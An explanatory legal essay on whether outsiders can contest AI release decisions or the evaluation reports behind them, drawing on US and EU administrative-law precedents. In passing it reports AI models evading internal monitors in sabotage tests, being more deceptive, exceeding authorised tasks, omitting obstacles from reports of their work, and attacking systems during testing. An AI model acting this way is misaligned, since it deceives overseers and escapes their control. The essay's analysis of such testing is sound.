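# Can outsiders challenge an AI release when only the earlier evaluation report is open to review?

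## Evaluation reports, release decisions and the people outside both

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and write up the results in documents with names such as system card, model report or safety assessment. The general term is *evaluation report*, meaning a document that records tests of a model's capabilities, risks or safeguards and exists before anyone decides on release. The *release decision* is the later decision to make the model available, to everyone or to selected users, with or without conditions.

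The law can treat an evaluation report differently from the decision to release a model. A court might agree to review only one of them, or neither. This matters most to *outsiders*, meaning anyone other than the developer and the authority that decides on the release, such as a customer, a competitor, somebody the model has harmed or a campaign group. An outsider who objects to a release has to find something that a court will review, and sometimes the only option is a report that the developer finished weeks earlier.

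### What an evaluation report contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* is a representative example, published on 3 September 2026, the day the company released the model. The tests cover how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its refusals) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file that the model reads). They also cover whether it stays within its authorised scope and whether people can still follow what it is doing from its written reasoning. Many results are given as figures, such as the model withstanding indirect prompt injection in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. The card includes some unflattering findings, such as that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. It also includes evaluations by two outside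 bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (part of the British government) and Apollo Research (a testing organisation).

Outsiders who want to contest a system card need to know what it describes. OpenAI ran its harmful-request benchmarks on the model without the product's safeguards, so the scores describe something that ordinary customers never use. By the end of September, OpenAI had also revised the card on three dates, and on 22 September it replaced some health-benchmark figures because the original tests had been misconfigured. OpenAI prepared the card before the release but, as it had announced, published the details only at launch, so the public got the evidence and the model on the same day.

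*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of system cards as uneven and adds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The word "evaluation" can mislead here, because in AI it means testing, whereas in the risk-management standards the paper follows, testing belongs to "risk analysis". "Risk evaluation" is the next stage, where somebody compares the results with criteria set in advance and decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the standards' terms, then, an AI evaluation report is mostly risk analysis, and risk evaluation happens in the release decision.

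A challenger would want the *release record* as well as the evaluation report. This file shows which version of the model the testers evaluated, what they found, who made the release decision, why, and under what conditions. A system card covers the findings and some of the conditions, but it does not have to name who decided or give the reasons.

### How a report gates a release

People call a release "gated" when it depends on an evaluation report. That dependence can be weak or strong, and its strength affects which complaints an outsider can make.

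The weakest gate requires only that the report exist. A developer passes even if the report is full of alarming results, and an outsider can complain only that the report is missing or incomplete. A much stronger gate requires a particular result. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's own policy on severe risks, commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Here an outsider would naturally complain that the tests were bad or that the result falls short. A duty to consider falls between these two gates. The decider must read and weigh the report but may then release the model anyway, much as an American agency may approve a project after studying an unfavourable environmental impact statement. An outsider can complain that the decider ignored the report, but can hardly complain that the decider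 drew the wrong conclusion from it.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) proposed that a licence to deploy a model should depend on both verified proof that the developer had carried out rigorous evaluations and a demonstration that the model would behave safely. A developer could therefore prove that it had evaluated its model rigorously and still be refused a licence because it had not shown that the model would behave safely.

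A release decision is also usually more than a plain yes or no. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after an internal test against recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. The model ran code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI responded by releasing the model with tighter default limits on higher-risk security requests. Releases also come in steps. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An outsider would have to choose which step to challenge.

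### Who decides

A developer often decides alone whether to release a model, under a safety policy it wrote itself. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company can also rewrite the policy. In August 2026, after one of its models had attacked the software platform Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI was looking to revise its policy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Unless a statute makes such a policy binding, outsiders have no obvious way to hold the company to the old version.

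Judicial review applies to public decisions, and a company's choice to offer or withhold a product is ordinarily private. A customer can still sue over a broken contract, and an injured person can sue for damages. In those cases the court rules on the contract or the injury and does not review the release decision.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows how little outsiders can challenge when only the earlier evaluation report is open to review. OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the predecessor, and a tendency to go beyond the authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't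 quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the model had also improved on "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

A business that had planned around the October launch had no order to appeal, because no public authority had made one. A researcher who welcomed the decision but wanted to see the evidence was hardly better off. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but that the newspaper's report did not identify them. OpenAI describes *Deployment safety*, its online collection of system cards, as covering how deployed models perform,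 and this model was never released to the public.

OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) linked the delay to OpenAI's wish for stronger safeguards. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledged that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This sounds close to one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard for release. The highlights that thezvi quotes compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra but not with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so they do not show which explanation is right. OpenAI could clarify this, but outsiders have no obvious legal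 means of making it do so.

Governments also examine models that developers share voluntarily. The British AI Security Institute does this, and Mint reported its finding that, in simulation, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target relies on). The institute had no power to refuse the model a licence because of that finding.

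The American framework of 2026, built around Executive Order 14409, is voluntary on paper. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only", and notes that the administration reportedly finalised it in early August and declined to make it public. Whether the framework is voluntary matters legally, because a court has little to examine if developers are free to ignore the government's view and that view changes nobody's rights. But if in practice no developer dares to release without the government's informal approval, an outsider can at least argue that the approval is a decision.

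A statute may require a report but leave the release decision to the company, which is roughly the position with the model report under the European Union's AI rules. Or it may require a permit, so that the release depends on a public decision. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls the second arrangement "release gate regulation" and expects it to grow out of the reporting requirement. Companies would first share their own test results, then independent bodies would also run tests, and eventually a regulator would authorise deployment or require more tests, more safeguards or more training.

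Smith would require licences throughout a model's life. In his example, Microsoft needs one for the data centre, and OpenAI needs one to train a model there and another to deploy it. Lawyers would recognise this as *staged authorisation*, a regime in which successive decisions each settle part of whether to grant permission. Environmental lawyers call this tiered permitting or tiered decision-making.

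The American version of this is still a proposal for frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* says new legislation would "almost certainly" be needed. Such a law would itself attract lawsuits. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) surveys the risk of challenges to approval rules under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. Developers would be the most likely plaintiffs, since the rules would bind them directly.

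### Reviewability, standing and timing

"You cannot challenge this" may mean that no court will examine the act, that this person may not bring the case, or that it is the wrong time to bring it. Suppose a regulator licenses a model on 1 March based on the developer's evaluation report, and a campaign group wants to sue.

The licence is a *reviewable act*, a decision that a court will examine because it has legal effects of its own. The release was unlawful on the last day of February, and the licence made it lawful. The developer's report changed nobody's legal position, so it is at most a *preparatory act*, a step towards a later decision. Courts normally don't examine such steps separately.

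*Standing* is a particular person's legal right to bring a challenge. A company whose systems the model has damaged may have standing even if the campaign group, making the same argument about the same licence, does not.

Timing could also defeat a challenge. In February the group would have been too early, because the regulator had not yet decided. A year later it will probably have missed a deadline. It may also be barred by *preclusion*, the rule that stops a party from raising a point that it raised, or could have raised, at an earlier stage.

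A challenger's options depend on the objection. If the act is not reviewable, a better plaintiff will not help. If the challenger lacks standing, somebody else may succeed with the same complaint. A challenger who is too early can wait, but one who is too late generally cannot fix the problem.

Confusing "not reviewable" with "too early" does the most harm with preparatory acts, because the two look alike there. A court that declines to examine a report will often add that the challenger can attack it later, in a case against the final decision. Attacking an earlier act while challenging a later one that relies on it is called an *incidental challenge*. Waiting helps the outsider only if a court will review the final decision, so it does not help when the company releases the model on its own authority.

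Leaving standing and timing aside, there are four possible positions. Apart from GPT-6.1 Astra, the examples are hypothetical.

| | Release reviewable | Release not reviewable |
|---|---|---|
| **Report reviewable** | A regulator certifies the evaluation report in a binding decision and later grants a separate licence to deploy. An outsider can contest either. | **CENTRAL CASE. A regulator certifies the evaluation report in a binding decision. The company then releases the model when and how it likes, with no further public decision.** |
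| **Report not reviewable** | A regulator grants a licence to deploy on the basis of the developer's own report. An outsider contests the licence and attacks the report incidentally. | OpenAI tests GPT-6.1 Astra and shelves it under its own standards. |

In the central case, the outsider has one early chance to bring a challenge, when the regulator certifies the report. The company may not yet have said who will get the model or with what restrictions, and those may be what the outsider objects to. Even a successful challenge may not stop the release. If the law makes a valid certificate a condition of release, overturning the certificate puts the release at risk, but if the law requires only that a report exist, the company may be able to continue.

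### What outsiders want

Outsiders who want to stop a release include people who fear harm from a model and those already harmed by one, such as Hugging Face, whose platform OpenAI's models breached in the summer of 2026. Speed matters to them more than almost anything else. Smith points out that once a developer has put a full model on the internet, anyone can download or modify it, so a judgment a year later can prevent little.

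Others want a restriction lifted, and they use the same report to argue the opposite case. According to Infobae, OpenAI concedes that the limits on GPT-6.2 hamper some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. No model in the GPT-6.2 tests managed to attack a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved, so a security researcher might argue that OpenAI overstated the danger. Competitors can be on either side, challenging a rival's release or a condition that a regulator has attached to their own access.

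The third thing outsiders may want is to see the file. Journalists, academics and bloggers such as thezvi, who works through system cards section by section, mostly want to know what the tests found and whether the decision followed from the findings. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research are also outsiders when they have no part in the decision, but they can test the model itself by cooperating with the developer, which is more access than most litigants could expect. Other outsiders often can't see the file because a private company holds it. A statutory right to documents does not depend on whether the release was a reviewable act, but such rights usually apply to public bodies, and in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra the test results belonged to OpenAI.

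## When an evaluation report can be challenged in its own right

A court can review an evaluation report in its own right only if a public body wrote or adopted it and it changes somebody's legal position. OpenAI's system cards meet neither condition. Review may be possible when a government does the testing or a statute gives the result legal force. The leading cases come from outside AI and concern endangered fish, the census, naval bases, wetlands, pesticides and an Italian oil mill.

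### The American test

Most lawsuits against U.S. federal agencies are brought under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a challenger take "final agency action" to court if no other lawsuit would give an adequate remedy. *Final agency action* is the American version of a reviewable act, and its usual definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making, so that it is no longer tentative, and also settles rights or obligations or has legal consequences. Hickman (2023) notes that the Court claimed to summarise existing law rather than change it. Go Syfert's *U.S. Army Corps of Eng'rs v. Hawkes Co*, a page that tracks later citations, lists federal district courts still relying on the test in 2026.

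*Bennett* was about water in the Klamath Irrigation Project, which the federal Bureau of Reclamation operates. The Bureau told the Fish and Wildlife Service that the project might affect two endangered species of fish. The Endangered Species Act required the Service to give the Bureau a *biological opinion*, a written account of how the project would affect the fish. The Service concluded that running the project as planned was likely to jeopardise the fish, and it proposed keeping certain reservoirs above a minimum level. The Bureau said it would comply. Ranchers and irrigation districts, who expected to get less water, sued the Service over its opinion.

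The government argued that the challengers were contesting the wrong decision, because the Bureau would decide what happened to the water and had no legal duty to follow the opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The Bureau still had to act, but the government did not dispute that the opinion completed the Service's own decision-making.

To be final, the opinion also had to have legal consequences. When the Service proposes an alternative, it must also issue an *incidental take statement*, which sets conditions for any harm that the project does to the species (to "take" an animal includes killing or capturing it). The Bureau could lawfully harm the fish if it met these conditions. Otherwise it risked civil fines of up to $25,000 per violation, and anyone who knowingly broke the law could go to prison for up to a year. The statement therefore worked as a permit and changed the Bureau's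 legal position, which was enough to make the opinion final even though the Bureau made the final decision on the project.

The opinion was also very influential in practice. The government itself told the Court that agencies very rarely go ahead with something that the Service has found likely to jeopardise a species. The Court relied on that influence in deciding whether the opinion had caused the ranchers' loss, which is part of standing. It said that the government had confused this question with finality, which it decided separately, based on the change in the Bureau's legal position. Someone challenging an AI evaluation should expect a court to separate the two questions in the same way. Evidence that every developer follows a government report would help to show that the report caused the harm, but would not make the report a final action.

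### Reports that a President may ignore

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). In the 1990 census, the Commerce Department allocated 922,819 military personnel serving overseas to the home states listed in their personnel files. This shifted one seat in the House of Representatives from Massachusetts to Washington State. Massachusetts sued, challenging the figures that the Commerce Secretary had reported to the President.

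The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Commerce Secretary's census report was not final, because the states became entitled to their House seats only when the President sent his statement to Congress. Until then, he could tell the Secretary to revise the census. On the day the Secretary delivered the report, the Commerce Department announced that it might still correct the figures.

Massachusetts reasonably replied that the President was only passing on the Secretary's decision, because dividing up the seats is arithmetic with a single right result once the population figures exist. The Court accepted that the arithmetic left him no choice. But it treated her report as a recommendation because no statute forced him to adopt her policy judgments about whom to count and where, however unlikely he was to reject them.

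Massachusetts could not use the APA against the President's statement either, because the Court held that the President is not an "agency". The state therefore could not contest the report or the decision under that Act, although the Court still considered its constitutional claims.

The Court contrasted the census report with *Japan Whaling* (1986), a case in which conservation groups sued because the Commerce Secretary had refused to certify that Japan was undermining international whaling rules. A certificate would have triggered sanctions automatically, whatever the President did, while the census report had no effect unless he acted.

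Two years later, in *Dalton v. Specter*, the Court applied the same reasoning to military base closures. An independent commission had held public hearings and recommended closing or realigning 82 bases, including the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. President Bush approved the list in July 1991. Two days before he sent Congress his certificate of approval, the plaintiffs sued, alleging that officials had broken the statute's rules in making their recommendations. The Court held that the recommendations were not final, because the President was free to reject them. Four justices would have left that question open. Justice Souter wrote in a concurrence that the President could reject the report "for a good reason, a bad reason, or no reason", and he relied on the base-closure statute rather than on the general test.

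A thorough public process does not make a report reviewable. The base-closure commission held hearings and produced a detailed list that had enormous consequences for the people of Philadelphia, but the list was not legally binding.

### A finding on its own

In *Bennett*, *Franklin* and *Dalton*, someone else had a later decision to make. *United States Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co., Inc.* (2016) involved something closer to a bare technical finding. The Clean Water Act restricts discharges into "the waters of the United States", and landowners often can't tell whether their property contains any. The Army Corps of Engineers will settle the question by issuing an "approved jurisdictional determination". According to Midpage, a legal research service, the companies in *Hawkes* wanted to mine peat in Minnesota, and the Corps found that the Act covered their land because of its connection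 to a river 120 miles away.

The Corps argued that its finding was not final and that the companies had other ways to get to court. They could finish applying for a permit and appeal if they lost, or they could start work and defend themselves if the government took action. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. An approved determination binds the Corps for five years, so a favourable one would have given the landowner what Nossaman's *Supreme Court Holds that Jurisdictional Determinations are Subject to Review* calls a "safe harbor" from government enforcement for that period. An unfavourable one withholds that protection, so the finding had legal consequences even though no permit decision had followed.

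The Corps also issues *preliminary* determinations, which are only advisory. Even if the scientific findings about a bog are identical, whether a court will review the determination depends on which kind the Corps issues. For an AI evaluation, legal status is likely to matter far more than how rigorous or alarming the document is.

### The European rule on preparatory acts

European Union law reaches a similar result. In December 1980 the European Commission told IBM that it had opened a competition case against the company. Slynn (1981), in *Opinion of Advocate General Sir Gordon Slynn*, recounts that after its own investigations and complaints from five companies, the Commission had taken the view that IBM held a dominant position. IBM asked the court to annul both the decision to open the case and the statement of objections, the formal list of charges.

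In *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of the European Communities* (1981), IBM challenged the Commission's statement of objections and failed. The European Court of Justice held that only measures with binding legal effects can be challenged, which rules out preparatory measures. The statement of objections did not require IBM to change anything. If the Commission eventually ruled against it, IBM could challenge that decision and raise any defects in the earlier steps at the same time.

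The same rule covers expert reports. In Case T-397/06, Dow AgroSciences asked the court to annul an opinion on its weedkiller haloxyfop-R by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses the risks of pesticide ingredients before the Commission decides whether to approve them. Two other manufacturers brought similar cases about carbosulfan and carbofuran. They also sought compensation for lost profits and damage to their reputations. edie's *Pesticides* reports that the court rejected the challenges because a measure must be binding and must distinctly change the applicant's legal position. AgroPages' *EU court rejects haloxyfop-R and carbosulfan cases* (2008) says the court regarded the opinion as "only an interim step". EFSA's opinions are probably the closest existing European equivalent of a government AI evaluation, since a scientific body assesses the danger and somebody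 else decides about the product.

*Tillack* is a European counterpart to *Franklin*. It concerned information that the EU's anti-fraud office had sent to national prosecutors. In its report on its work in 2006, the Court of First Instance (the lower EU court, now called the General Court) explained that the prosecutors had to take the information seriously but could decide what to do with it. Because the duty to consider the information did not make it binding, sending it was not a reviewable act.

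An intermediate step can still be reviewable if it has a final legal effect of its own. For example, a company under investigation may claim that a document is confidential and that the Commission has no right to read it. The Court of First Instance said in its report for 2007 that the company can challenge a refusal of this claim immediately, because the refusal removes a legal protection regardless of how the Commission later decides the case. An AI developer could make the same argument if a regulator decided to publish trade secrets from an evaluation. The decision to publish would be reviewable even if the evaluation was not.

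### When one authority's opinion binds another

Sometimes the body that writes an opinion and the body that makes the decision answer to different courts. In 1988 the Italian company Oleificio Borelli applied for money from a European farm fund to build an oil mill in Liguria. The fund could pay only if the competent national authority gave a favourable opinion (Vanhamme, 1994, *Case C-97/91, Oleificio Borelli Spa v. Commission of the European Communities*). The region first supported the project and then withdrew its approval. The Commission refused the money, and Borelli sued the Commission.

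In *Oleificio Borelli* (1992), the European Court of Justice said that it could not rule on whether an Italian region had acted lawfully. The region's negative opinion left the Commission no choice but to refuse, so a mistake by the region did not make the Commission's refusal unlawful. That would have left Borelli without a court to hear its complaint. The Court therefore held that Italian courts had to review the region's opinion because it decided the result, even if Italian procedure would normally treat it as a preparatory step.

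*Berlusconi* (Case C-219/17, 2018) had the opposite set-up. Silvio Berlusconi's holding company, Fininvest, wanted to keep a large stake in a bank. The Bank of Italy examined the application and sent a proposal to the European Central Bank, which alone had the power to decide and did not have to accept the proposal. The Court held that Italian courts could not review the Bank of Italy's preparatory steps. The EU courts had to review the final decision and could consider any errors by the Bank of Italy that had affected it.

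The two cases give a workable rule for finding the right court. If the opinion binds the decider, the challenger should go to the court that supervises the opinion's author, and otherwise to the court that supervises the decider.

### Four invented AI reports

The American and European cases both suggest that a report is reviewable to the extent that it binds. American law has exceptions even for binding reports, since a statute can rule out review or leave a matter entirely to an agency's discretion. A report may also bind only in part. If a public testing office examined large AI models before release, an outsider's options for challenging its report would depend on the legal consequences of the result.

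If the report is purely advisory, the office might find that a model is good at breaking into computer networks and recommend a delay, but the developer could still release it. American and European courts would probably not review the report, because it changes nobody's legal position. The developer might lose customers because of it, or a campaign group might think it far too lenient, but neither would likely be enough for a court to review it. The manufacturers who complained about EFSA's opinions also said that their reputations had suffered, and the courts still did not hear their complaints.

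The case for allowing a challenge to the report itself is much stronger if the law forbids releasing a model without a pass. A fail would then block the release, and a pass would make it lawful, much as the incidental take statement made it lawful to harm the fish. The developer could challenge a fail, and an outsider with standing could challenge a pass.

This changes if a separate authority issues the licence. A fail might then be binding because it rules out a licence, while a pass only lets the application continue, as with Liguria's opinion. The developer could challenge a fail in court immediately, but outsiders who thought a pass was too generous would have to wait for the licence. A drafter could create this imbalance unintentionally by making a pass necessary but not sufficient for a licence.

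A fail that the licensing authority can override with written reasons is the most difficult of the four. The argument for review is that the fail creates a legal duty to give reasons, and *Bennett* requires only legal consequences. The Service's biological opinion also put this burden on the Bureau. But the Bureau faced penalties as well, and the Court relied on the permit when it found the opinion final. Without anything like that, an overridable fail looks more like the information in *Tillack*, which prosecutors had to take seriously but could decline to act on. A European court would probably refuse to review it. An American court might go either way, and the challenger's chances would improve if overriding a fail exposed the developer to liability. If the statute gave the President personally the power to override, *Franklin* and *Dalton* would be serious obstacles, because neither the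 fail nor the President's decision would be reviewable under the APA.

The office might instead find that a model crosses a capability threshold, such as the ability to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help. If the law then imposes extra security measures automatically, the finding resembles the certificate that the groups wanted in *Japan Whaling* or the determination in *Hawkes*, and the developer could challenge it. If an official must first decide whether to act on the finding, as with a separate designation of a "covered frontier model", it is more natural to challenge the official's decision.

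An outsider is more likely to object to a finding that the model falls below the threshold. *Hawkes* helps the outsider if the finding gives the developer some protection, such as a promise that the regulator will not reopen the question for five years. If the finding changes nothing, the outsider has little to challenge. A developer's finding under its own policy, such as OpenAI deciding that a model has not reached "High" under its Preparedness Framework, is not an agency action.

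### Influence without legal force

Under this principle, a report can determine what happens without ever being open to review. If the Endangered Species Act had included no permit or penalties, agencies might still have followed nearly every biological opinion, but the ranchers would have had a much weaker case. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, criticises the second half of the *Bennett* test on similar grounds. That half seems to stop courts from reviewing non-binding guidance until an agency takes enforcement action, and a company that obeys the guidance may never give the agency a reason to act.

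Informal government testing of AI models could easily work like this. A developer that hears privately that officials are worried about its model may delay the release, and there would be no order for anyone to contest. Officials who want to avoid litigation also have a reason to keep their reports advisory.

An evaluation report's practical importance is unlikely to be enough to make it reviewable under the APA. Massachusetts lost a seat in Congress and still could not get the census report reviewed under that statute in *Franklin*. A challenger could still cite older American cases, because the Court acknowledged in *Franklin* that it had previously asked whether an action directly affects a company's day-to-day business. A government verdict on a flagship model might well have that effect.

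There is a decent case for the strict rule. Testers need to be able to record provisional and even mistaken findings without defending each one in court. In *Bennett*, the Supreme Court refused to read the Endangered Species Act as allowing a lawsuit over every procedural error, including errors in matters the agency had not yet resolved. AI evaluations also change quickly, and a court reviewing the first version of the GPT-6 Astra card would have been examining figures that OpenAI had already replaced.

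The usual reply to complaints about the strict rule is that the final decision can still be challenged. In the Court of First Instance's *Cimenteries CBR SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1992), cement producers in a competition case complained that the Commission would not show them its whole file. The court would not hear the complaint at that stage, but said they might be able to use the refusal in a challenge to the final decision. Similarly, although a pesticide manufacturer could not sue over an EFSA opinion by itself, the Court of First Instance (2009) considered EFSA's assessment of the insecticide malathion in a case against the Commission's refusal to approve it.

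The reply is sound when a public authority makes the final decision and a court can hear the whole complaint in time. It fails when the company alone decides on release. It also fails if a bad report persuades the developer to abandon the model, because there is then no release decision to challenge.

A later case may also be a poor substitute for an early one. In *Dow AgroSciences v. National Marine Fisheries* (2011), pesticide manufacturers sued over a biological opinion on their insecticides before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had acted on it. The trial court dismissed the case because an appeals court could review the opinion along with the EPA's eventual order. The appeals court reversed the dismissal, holding that the opinion was already final under *Bennett* and that waiting would not give the manufacturers an adequate remedy. A court reviewing the EPA's order might also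 have asked only whether the EPA was entitled to rely on the opinion, which is easier to show than that the opinion was right. Three years after losing in Europe, Dow had won the right in America to challenge an expert body's opinion on its pesticides before the regulator acted. Unlike EFSA's opinion, the American one had legal force of its own.

Delay is another obstacle. The Commission banned malathion and three other pesticide ingredients in June 2007. Agence Europe's *Pesticide ban to remain in place pending Court of First Instance decision* (2007) reports that the companies asked for the bans to be suspended while they sued, but the court's president refused because they had not shown serious and irreparable damage. The malathion judgment came in September 2009, more than two years after the ban. By contrast, OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in eleven weeks. Unless a court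 suspends a release at the start of a case, the developer may have already replaced the model by the time the court rules on the evaluation report.

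## Who has standing at each stage

A court that is willing to review a report will still not hear everyone who objects to it. The ranchers in *Bennett* could sue because the biological opinion threatened their water supply. Someone whose only complaint was that the Service had misjudged the fish could not have sued. American, EU and English courts each have their own rule about who has enough at stake, so the same outsider can have standing under one rule but not another.

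### Injury, causation and redressability

The American rule comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court gave the standard statement of it in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff must show a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is imminent, and must show that the defendant's conduct caused it. A favourable judgment must also be likely to remedy the injury, a requirement lawyers call *redressability*.

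The Endangered Species Act makes federal agencies consult before they fund projects that could wipe out a species. In 1986 the government exempted projects abroad, and conservation groups sued. One member, Joyce Kelly, had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, and another, Amy Skilbred, had visited the site of an American-funded development in Sri Lanka. Both said they meant to go back, but Skilbred told a lawyer she didn't know when, only that it would not be the next year. The Court held that "some day" intentions do not make an injury imminent. It also rejected the theory that anyone with a professional interest in a species, such as a zoo's elephant keeper, could sue.

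Four justices also found a redressability problem. The groups had sued the Interior Secretary, but other agencies were paying for the projects and denied that his rules bound them. The American aid agency had provided less than 10% of the money for the Sri Lankan project, which might have gone ahead without that money. An outsider challenging a government evaluation report would face the same objection if the developer could lawfully release the model even after a court overturned the report.

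The Supreme Court said that a person the government regulates will usually have little trouble establishing standing. When someone complains that the government has regulated another party too lightly, "much more is needed", because the injury depends on what that other party chooses to do. Most outsiders who object to an AI release are in this second position.

The Court said that people with a procedural right to protect a concrete interest of their own need not meet the usual standards for redressability and immediacy. Someone living beside the site of a proposed dam can sue over a missing environmental impact statement without showing that the statement would have changed the licence, even if the dam is years from completion, but someone at the other end of the country cannot. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that plaintiffs must still have a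 concrete injury.

### Contesting somebody else's approval

The nearest precedent for a challenge to an AI release is probably the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The FDA approves drugs on evidence that the manufacturer submits. In 2016 it relaxed its conditions for the abortion drug mifepristone, allowing use up to ten weeks of pregnancy instead of seven and requiring one visit instead of three. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement for that one visit. Doctors and medical associations who opposed abortion, and who neither prescribed nor used the drug, sued to reverse the changes.

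The Court held unanimously that the doctors had no standing. They feared having to treat complications against their consciences, but federal law already let them refuse. They also said that extra patients would take up their time and raise their insurance costs. The Court found no good evidence of this and also thought the connection too remote. It said that the prospect of more crash victims would not give an emergency-room doctor standing to sue a federal agency for raising a speed limit from 65 to 80 miles per hour.

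The medical associations had paid for their own studies of mifepristone and for petitions to the FDA. The Court said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". It distinguished *Havens* (1982), in which a landlord had given false information about vacant flats to a housing charity's employees and so disrupted the charity's counselling service. An AI safety group that tests models because it distrusts the official report resembles the associations. The group would be more like the housing charity if a developer gave it false data and so ruined a testing service the group ran for others.

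Outsiders can still have standing under the decision, but they must show a "predictable chain of events" leading from the government's action to their injury. The Supreme Court listed people who often can, including competitors, customers, suppliers, users of a public park and owners of neighbouring property. A report's practical influence can help establish that chain, as it did in *Bennett*.

Article III binds only the federal courts. State courts have their own standing rules, and some are more generous.

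### Missing information as an injury

An outsider may be able to avoid the long chain of events by complaining that the report is missing. In the Supreme Court case *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998), voters believed that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying organisation, was a "political committee" under campaign finance law and so had to disclose its donors and spending. The Federal Election Commission disagreed and dismissed their complaint.

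The court held, by six votes to three, that the voters had standing. They had suffered a concrete injury because they did not get information that a statute allegedly required the organisation to publish and that would have helped them judge candidates. They had standing even though millions of other voters had suffered the same injury, and even though the Commission might correct its legal mistake and then use its discretion to reach the same result. An AI regulator that had cleared a model on a wrong reading of the law could likewise clear it again after losing in court.

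In *Informational Standing*, Sunstein (1999) describes disclosure laws as an alternative to direct government control of conduct. A duty to publish a model's test results fits that description well.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed who has standing to sue. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses seek damages for the false flag, but not the other 6,332 people in the case, whose errors had stayed in the bureau's files.

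Many of the plaintiffs also complained that TransUnion had sent them legally required information in the wrong format. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) lists three reasons the Court found no informational injury. The plaintiffs had received the information, the law in question, unlike the law in *Akins*, did not entitle the general public to it, and they had identified no harmful consequence. The Court said they made no effort to explain how the formatting had stopped them from asking for corrections.

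An outsider's standing to sue over an AI evaluation report depends heavily on the wording of the disclosure law. If a statute requires publication and the report never appears, a hospital that needs it to choose a model has a good informational claim. The claim is weaker if the statute requires the developer to send the report only to a regulator. A reader who has the report and objects to its layout has almost no claim.

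### Direct and individual concern in the EU

A person can ask the EU courts to annul an act addressed to them, subject to the deadline and the rule on preparatory acts. Anyone else must usually show that the act is of "direct and individual concern" to them. Direct concern means the act itself changes the challenger's legal position and leaves no real discretion to whoever implements it.

The test for individual concern comes from *Plaumann* (Case 25/62, 1963). The European Commission had refused to let Germany reduce the customs duty on clementines from outside the Community, and Plaumann, an importer, sued. The Court of Justice said that Plaumann could challenge the decision only if it affected him because of qualities peculiar to him or circumstances that set him apart from everyone else. He lost because anyone could start importing clementines.

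A harm that many people share is therefore hard for any of them to litigate. In *Carvalho* (Case C-565/19 P, 2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's targets for cutting greenhouse gases were too weak. They said climate change affected each of them differently, but the Court held that they were not individually concerned.

Since 2009, an applicant has been able to challenge a "regulatory act" without showing individual concern, provided the act directly concerns them and needs no implementing measures. The Court of Justice has read "regulatory act" to mean a measure of general application that is not legislation. A Commission rule on how all developers must test their models could qualify, but a certificate for one named model probably would not. Even with the general rule, a bank would have trouble showing direct concern, because a duty on developers does not change the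 bank's legal position.

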